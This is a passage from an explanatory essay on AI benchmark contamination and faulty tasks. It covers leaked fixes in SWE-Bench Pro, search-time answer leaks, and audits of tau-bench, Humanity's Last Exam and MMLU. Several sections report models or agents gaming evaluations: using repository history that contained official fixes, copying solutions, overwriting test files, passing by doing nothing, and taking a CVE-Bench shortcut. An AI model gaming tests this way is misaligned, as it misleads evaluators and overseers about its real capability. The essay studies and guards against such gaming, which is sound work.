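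The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had a different leak: its test environment included each project's full history, which contained the official fix. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 using this information in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because models had copied solutions this way.

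OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation too, though for a different reason. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

A leak in the environment is easier to fix than one in the training data. When the research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all project history after the original issue and blocks network access (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). But sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check which found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench fixes.

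### When is reading the wiki cheating?

Tasks based on a wiki raise a different problem, because developers may deliberately train agents on the same pages. MineDojo (2022) distributes about 7,000 pages from the Minecraft Wiki, including recipes, tables and step-by-step tutorials. MCU takes many of its tasks from the same wiki, so training on these pages probably gives an agent instructions for some of them.

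To train the Minecraft agent OmniJARVIS, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024, *OmniJARVIS Unified Vision-Language-Action Tokenization Enables Open-World Instruction Following Agents*) wrote questions based on wiki pages and used a language model to expand them into 300,000 conversations. They then tested the agent on tasks such as chopping trees and obtaining a diamond pickaxe, and name Minecraft Universe as the setting.

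This doesn't imply cheating. OmniJARVIS also trained on about ten times as much text and action data from recorded games, which it needed to learn how to move and use tools. An agent needs those skills to find diamonds before it can use the recipe for a diamond pickaxe.

Whether knowledge of the source is a problem depends on what people want the score to predict. An agent can be allowed to know Minecraft's recipes if the goal is to predict how well it plays the game, since human players learn them too. But if the goal is to find out whether it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world, an agent that has read the wiki can score well without working them out. Similarly, a model's familiarity with Django will help a developer whose website runs on Django, but not a company whose software is private.

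*MineExplorer* (2026) is designed to test exploration without requiring expert knowledge. A language model in its task-writing system looks for recipes and rules that a general-purpose agent wouldn't know, checks them against a wiki, and requests changes. *Odyssey* (2024), by contrast, uses a multiple-choice quiz that GPT-4 wrote based on the Minecraft Wiki. A model can fairly prepare for such a quiz by reading the wiki, as long as it hasn't seen the questions.

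Builders can measure how much the knowledge matters by running each task with and without the relevant page. If the page helps one agent a lot and another hardly at all, the second agent may already know its contents or be unable to use them. The 85 OSWorld tasks with explicit instructions in public documentation would be good candidates for this test.

### What a random start protects

Builders who generate tasks from simulator data can change the situation every time. For example, Zheng and colleagues vary MCU's starting states, so an agent has to find the tree or cow in front of it and can't succeed just by repeating memorized key presses.

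A random start doesn't hide the goal, the recipe or the usual strategy. An agent may begin in a different cave each time, but it will still need at least a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The protection is also weak if the program chooses from only a few starting points, because an agent could practice on all of them.

*EviCraft* (2026) uses ten saved Minecraft worlds, each with a fixed starting point, which makes comparisons fairer because no agent gets an easier world by luck. But the paper identifies the worlds by their seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its terrain, so a developer could explore them in advance and learn where the ore is. Benchmark designers could largely keep comparisons fair and prevent this preparation by giving every agent the same worlds and keeping the seeds secret until after the test.

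Builders who want to hide the rules as well have to change them. A Minecraft benchmark could give familiar items new recipes and, as in Seth and colleagues' grid world, not show them to the agent. That would be a better test of learning, but a worse test of how well an agent plays the standard game.

### Private tasks and marker strings

A newly brainstormed task is unpublished, but it may still resemble something in the training data, because people borrow ideas from websites and language models tend to repeat familiar ones. A model-written task can also favor the model that wrote it (the self-bias described earlier), even if the task was in no model's training data.

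Builders can preserve this advantage by keeping the tasks private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it when three unrelated open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. But they had to send the questions to companies' servers to test commercial models. They thought companies would typically not train on the questions, but kept a few extra problems in reserve in case they were wrong. If a later model did much better on the used problems than on the reserve, that would suggest a leak, though a small reserve can reveal only a large leak.

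Keeping tasks private protects less when they come from public material. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* describes a private set of 858 tasks, the largest of the benchmark's three sets. These 858 tasks come from public code projects, so a model may have been trained on the code and the fix without being trained on the task. GDPval's unreleased tasks are probably safer in this respect, because professionals based them on their own work.

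Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. People found the problems in SWE-bench Verified partly because anyone could read its tasks and tests.

Builders who publish their tasks can add a unique sequence of characters, called a marker string or canary string, to every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The string also serves as a simple memory test, since a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on a marked file.

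The string works only if developers filter for it and if it stays with the text. Someone who posts a question on a forum, translates it or discusses the answer will usually leave the string out. OpenAI therefore also recommends password protection, which keeps out automated crawlers but can't stop people who have the password from sharing what they read.

Model-written text is harder to control. If a model has memorized a benchmark question and a developer asks it to write thousands of practice problems, some may closely resemble the original but lack its marker, and then enter another model's training data. Math-Shepherd may be an example of such an indirect leak, although Zhang and colleagues did not prove it.

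### Answers found during the test

Research agents, which search the web to answer difficult questions, can find a benchmark's answers even if the model behind them was never trained on the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six medical benchmarks. Many of the questions come from exams, and people have copied them onto forums and study websites.

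They distinguish three kinds of leak. The mildest is a search result that points to a likely source of benchmark questions, such as a dataset website. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question but not the answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer. A program compared each page's wording with the question, and a language model judged whether the page contained the answer. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, this method found 83.3% of the answer leaks, with no false positives.

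Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches the team could inspect. These are the shares of questions for which it found the answer, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical questions) | 149 | 2.0% |
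| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers it found. Web search had raised its overall score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Excluding those questions would lower the score to about 84.9%, so detected answer leaks explain only a small part of the gain.

The paper's headline claim that leaks can raise scores by up to 4% is less convincing. The figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions without a suspicious search result. That gap amounts to about three correct answers on those 77 questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such results than it did overall. Questions with and without suspicious results may also differ in difficulty.

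Commercial agents vary widely in how often they find leaked answers. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer 60 times. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Whether search exposes the answers therefore depends on where the tasks came from and where the agent looks.

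Blocking the web would prevent these leaks, but it would also keep research agents from using the skill they are supposed to have. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search. Builders could remove copies of the questions from the collection beforehand, as long as they keep the documents a person would need to work out the answers.

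## Audits of released tasks: how many are broken, and why

A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers, or finds them online, can score points even where the answer key is wrong, so someone has to audit the benchmark after its release to find out how many tasks have wrong answers or other faults. The auditors may be the builders, outside specialists or AI models. They may compare each answer with their own solution, published research or the benchmark's written rules, and they may check every task, a random sample or only the tasks that models fail. All of these choices affect the error rate they report.

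### How broken tasks change a score

Suppose nobody can pass 20 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. A system that solves 95% of the valid tasks passes 171 of 180, so it scores 85.5% overall. It seems to have 14.5 points left to gain, but better work could add only 4.5. In general:

score = (1 − *b*) × *v* + *b* × *g*

Here *b* is the share of invalid tasks, and *v* and *g* are the system's success rates on valid and invalid tasks. In the example, *g* is zero. If the 20 invalid tasks accepted any answer, *g* would be 1 and the same system would score 95.5%.

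Tasks that no system can pass lower every score but don't change how systems rank. A second system that solves 93% of the valid tasks would score 83.7%, still behind the first. But if it had also memorized the wrong answers that the benchmark accepts for six of the 20 invalid tasks, it would score 86.7% and rank above the first, which solves more of the valid tasks.

Auditors often look only at the tasks that models fail, because impossible tasks will be among them. In the example, the first system fails 29 tasks and 20 of those are invalid, so such an audit would give an error rate of 69% when the true rate is 10%. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified has this problem, since it covers only 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of them, which is 16% of the full 500. An audit of failures also misses tasks that accept wrong solutions.

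### τ-bench: tasks from a small team

A small team wrote the tasks in τ-bench, the simulated help desk. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 50 airline and 115 retail tasks by hand. Each task has a recorded solution, which the benchmark runs to produce the database state that the agent has to match. If that solution is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly fails.

In one retail task, the recorded solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the recorded solution gave a customer $150 for a delayed flight. The airline's rules allow this only when the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In three other airline tasks, the recorded solution contained no action where the agent should have cancelled, changed or made a booking, so an agent that did nothing would pass and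 a competent one would fail.

Cuadron and colleagues list corrected solutions for 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks. Some of the corrections probably never affected a score, because scoring depends mainly on the final state of the database. About eight of the retail corrections only allow the same changes in a different order, or remove or replace a lookup or calculation.

They also found that 31 airline and 53 retail instructions gave too little detail. In one case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. An agent can still pass such a task by luck. Overall, they estimate that faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

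Keren and colleagues used a narrower definition when they tested TASTE's solver check. They compared τ²-Bench's copy of the tasks with the corrected version and called a task invalid if the correction changed an action or rewrote much of the instruction. They left out tasks with minor fixes, such as a change in capitalization. By this count, 8 of 50 airline tasks and 9 of 86 retail tasks were invalid.

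The share of faulty airline tasks is therefore 16% by Keren and colleagues' count, about 30% judging by the 70% ceiling, 48% if every corrected solution counts as a fault, and 62% if every vague instruction does. Both teams counted changed actions, so their definitions don't fully explain why one found 8 faulty tasks and the other 24. τ²-Bench's copy of the tasks may already have included some repairs, although Cuadron and colleagues write that the same problems persisted there.

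The corrections had a large effect on airline scores. These are percentages of tasks solved before and after, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 → 78.9 | 77.1 → 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 73.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 → 58.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. If the original ceiling was about 70%, fixing the impossible tasks could add at most about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained 33.6, so some of its gain must come from the clearer instructions or from chance. Clearer instructions may also have removed some fair difficulty, since part of a help desk's job is to find out what a vague customer wants.

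### What later benchmarks inherited

τ²-Bench took over the airline and retail tasks when it added telecom. According to Cuadron and colleagues, its builders acknowledged that the old instructions were vague, but adding a new subject did not repair them. Anyone who then borrowed from τ²-Bench could inherit the faults at second hand.

Some teams noticed these faults. *ReIn* (2026), which tests whether agents can recover from misunderstandings in a conversation, reuses τ-bench and had to filter out its "noisy annotations" first. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench bases its main results on a cleaned selection of the airline tasks, which excludes, among others, tasks with past dates that make the customer's request impossible. TASTE avoided the known faults because it started from the corrected version.

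Reuse can therefore spread repairs as well as errors, but only if each new team knows the repairs exist. It also makes scores harder to compare, because an airline score on "τ-bench" may now refer to the original 50 tasks, the corrected 50 or Princeton's smaller selection. GPT-5's results show how much the choice can matter.

Repairs don't always have such a large effect. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of τ³-Banking, a later benchmark in the same family. The new version updated tasks and fixed a grader that had misjudged some agents after they recovered from a setback. Together with changes to other tests, the update raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same.

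### Humanity's Last Exam: questions from outside experts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions on many academic subjects. Scale Labs reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote them and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. This filter favors bad questions as well as hard ones, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 good questions and all 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Harbor-Index also kept tasks that models mostly failed, which made the later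 search for faulty tasks more necessary.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research. FutureHouse used human experts and AI to compare the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It found that the research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of them, and it released a smaller, checked set. According to the article, the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, so bad questions could get through.

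Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had several experts review each question in a health-focused set, and the experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue that FutureHouse's figure is higher partly because its method was closer to this stricter rule. That seems a fair point about the gap between the two audits, but an 18% error rate is still high.

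In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written explanation separately. Several leading models tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections, and the team settled on 1,143 revised versions. It marked the remaining 689 questions as uncertain.

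More than 668 questions, or 27%, may have been sound, because many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. The paper's results suggest how many revisions could affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text questions. If results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text questions. Several other models' results give the same figure. Some of these changes only repaired notation that a reader might have understood anyway.

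Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The solver must say how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer might defend the original answer.

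The audit's results also depend on what its experts could judge. Among questions not approved in the first stage, about 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong, while most answers in engineering and the humanities were marked uncertain. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science. An "uncertain" label may therefore indicate a shortage of specialists rather than a bad question.

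After the corrections, scores on the full set of text questions rose by about 8 to 12 points. The seven models stayed in the same order, except that a tie for fourth place was broken. The formula predicts this when all systems do about equally badly on the invalid questions. The team works for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained only 8.2 points, no more than most of its competitors. The auditors also used models to help find and repair faults, which could have moved some answers toward those that models tend to give.

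The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, with all open-answer questions. About a quarter of the original questions were multiple choice. HLE-Diamond now counts toward the firm's main index, and the original HLE is listed as a legacy test.

A smaller set gives somewhat less precise scores. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 1.0 with 2,500. The lost precision matters little if the refinement removes errors that shift scores by eight points or more. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as in quality.

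### MMLU: questions from existing exams

Many of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, came from practice exams and other online material. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues re-examined 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, such as an unclear question, a wrong answer or more than one right answer. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, and in virology 57% of the questions checked had errors. Zhai and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that annotation errors can affect model rankings.

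MMLU's faulty questions are now mainly of historical interest. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the HLE paper, notes that models already exceed 90% on MMLU, close to the 93.5% that a perfect system would score if it failed every faulty question. Its replacements include HLE and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, like MMLU, as a legacy test.

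### Ten agent benchmarks

To develop a general checklist for agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards. They examined ten in depth: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

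"Seven of ten" is the number of benchmarks with at least one kind of problem, not the share of bad tasks. The team ran experiments on several of the benchmarks to find out how much the problems mattered. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
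| τ-bench, airline | An agent can pass by doing nothing or by listing the whole database | An agent without the skill can score 40% |
| CVE-Bench | The check looks for a command in a log, not for whether it ran | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scoring accepts extra answers and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
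| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the release | 28 points too low |

The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench measure what an agent could gain by exploiting the fault, not what ordinary agents had gained from it. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and replace the files without the password. KernelBench's figure instead measures an error in reported results, because it comes from re-examining code that an AI system had already produced.

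The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Website changes broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), and a score can be 28 points too low only if the agent would have solved all 13.

Most of these faults have little to do with where the task ideas came from. If the agent can rewrite the tests, a brainstormed task is as easy to cheat on as one from a wiki. OSWorld is the clearest exception, because its tasks relied on live websites, which then changed. Even there, saving a copy of each site would have avoided the problem without changing the source.

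### Error rates by source

The table brings together the audits that allow an error rate to be calculated.

| Source | Tasks checked | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | τ-bench, all 50 airline tasks | The recorded solution needed any correction | 48% |
| Small team | τ-bench, all 115 retail tasks | The same | 16% |
| Small team | 50 airline tasks, compared by Keren and colleagues | A changed action or a largely rewritten instruction | 16% |
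| Small team | 86 retail tasks, without minor fixes | The same | 10% |
| Expert submissions | HLE chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Expert submissions | HLE, health-focused set | Experts disagree with the answer after several reviews | 18% |
| Expert submissions | HLE, text questions | The question or answer was revised | About 26% |
| Existing exams | MMLU, 5,700 questions | Unclear, or no single correct answer in the key | 6.5% |
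| Mostly online guides and forums | OSWorld, 46 Chrome tasks | A changed website broke the task | 28% |
| Records of real work | SWE-bench Verified, 138 tasks o3 had trouble with | Serious flaws in the tests or description | 59% |

The audits selected tasks and counted errors differently, so their results don't establish that exams are the best source and records of real work the worst. The SWE-bench Verified figure comes only from tasks that a strong model had trouble with, while Gema and colleagues checked questions from every subject. The OSWorld row counts a single kind of fault. The airline tasks alone have error rates of 16% and 48% under two definitions, a bigger gap than between most of the sources.

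The questions also differ in difficulty. Many people can check a school-level answer, but perhaps only a few can check a research-level one. HLE would probably have a higher error rate than MMLU even if the same experts had written both, particularly because HLE's makers kept only questions that models got wrong. People have also had years to find faults in the older sets.

The table has no row for benchmarks brainstormed by language models or for simulator data. For MCU, the only estimate comes from its builders, and it covers whether the tasks are solvable, not whether the scoring works.

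### Which checks find which faults

Having people solve tasks again is the best way to find wrong answers and missing information. People noticed that an exchange broke the shop's rules. A program would have missed this because the faulty solution ran without an error and produced the state that the benchmark then treated as correct. But one person's disagreement is weak evidence on hard questions, as the rise from 18% to 25% in HLE's own review shows. Human testers also tend to miss the shortcuts that agents take.

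Running tasks in the simulator reveals different faults, such as missing files, broken websites and actions the software doesn't allow. The simplest test is to run the official solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official solutions failed the tests for 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict for another 10. One more environment would not build. *Veritas* treats these as problems with its own setup rather than faulty tasks, so a failed run shows only that the task needs a closer look. Repeating runs also helps, because 2 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified gave different verdicts on the same solution.

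A second check is to run something that should fail. An agent that does nothing takes almost no compute to run, and it would have revealed the 38% score on τ-bench before the release. It failed every remaining Terminal-Bench task. *Veritas* then altered the official solutions and found that the tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions. Fifteen of those had the same effect as the original, so accepting them was correct. The other 29 could be valid alternatives or signs of a weak test, and someone has to read the task to decide which.

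Strong models can help choose which tasks people should check. In HLE, models were often very confident in answers that were wrong according to the key. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. If several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking. But the models may all be making the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

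Automatic flags followed by human review can also work for agent tasks. *D3-Gym* (2026) used a tool called BenchGuard to look for faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. After reviewing the flags, the researchers revised the instructions for nine tasks and corrected the reference programs or results for three others. Scores often changed by only one or two tasks. The team checked only what the tool flagged, so it may have missed other faults.

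Unexpected successes deserve as much attention as failures. On CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack in trial runs, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. The task was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could get credit by contacting the server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.
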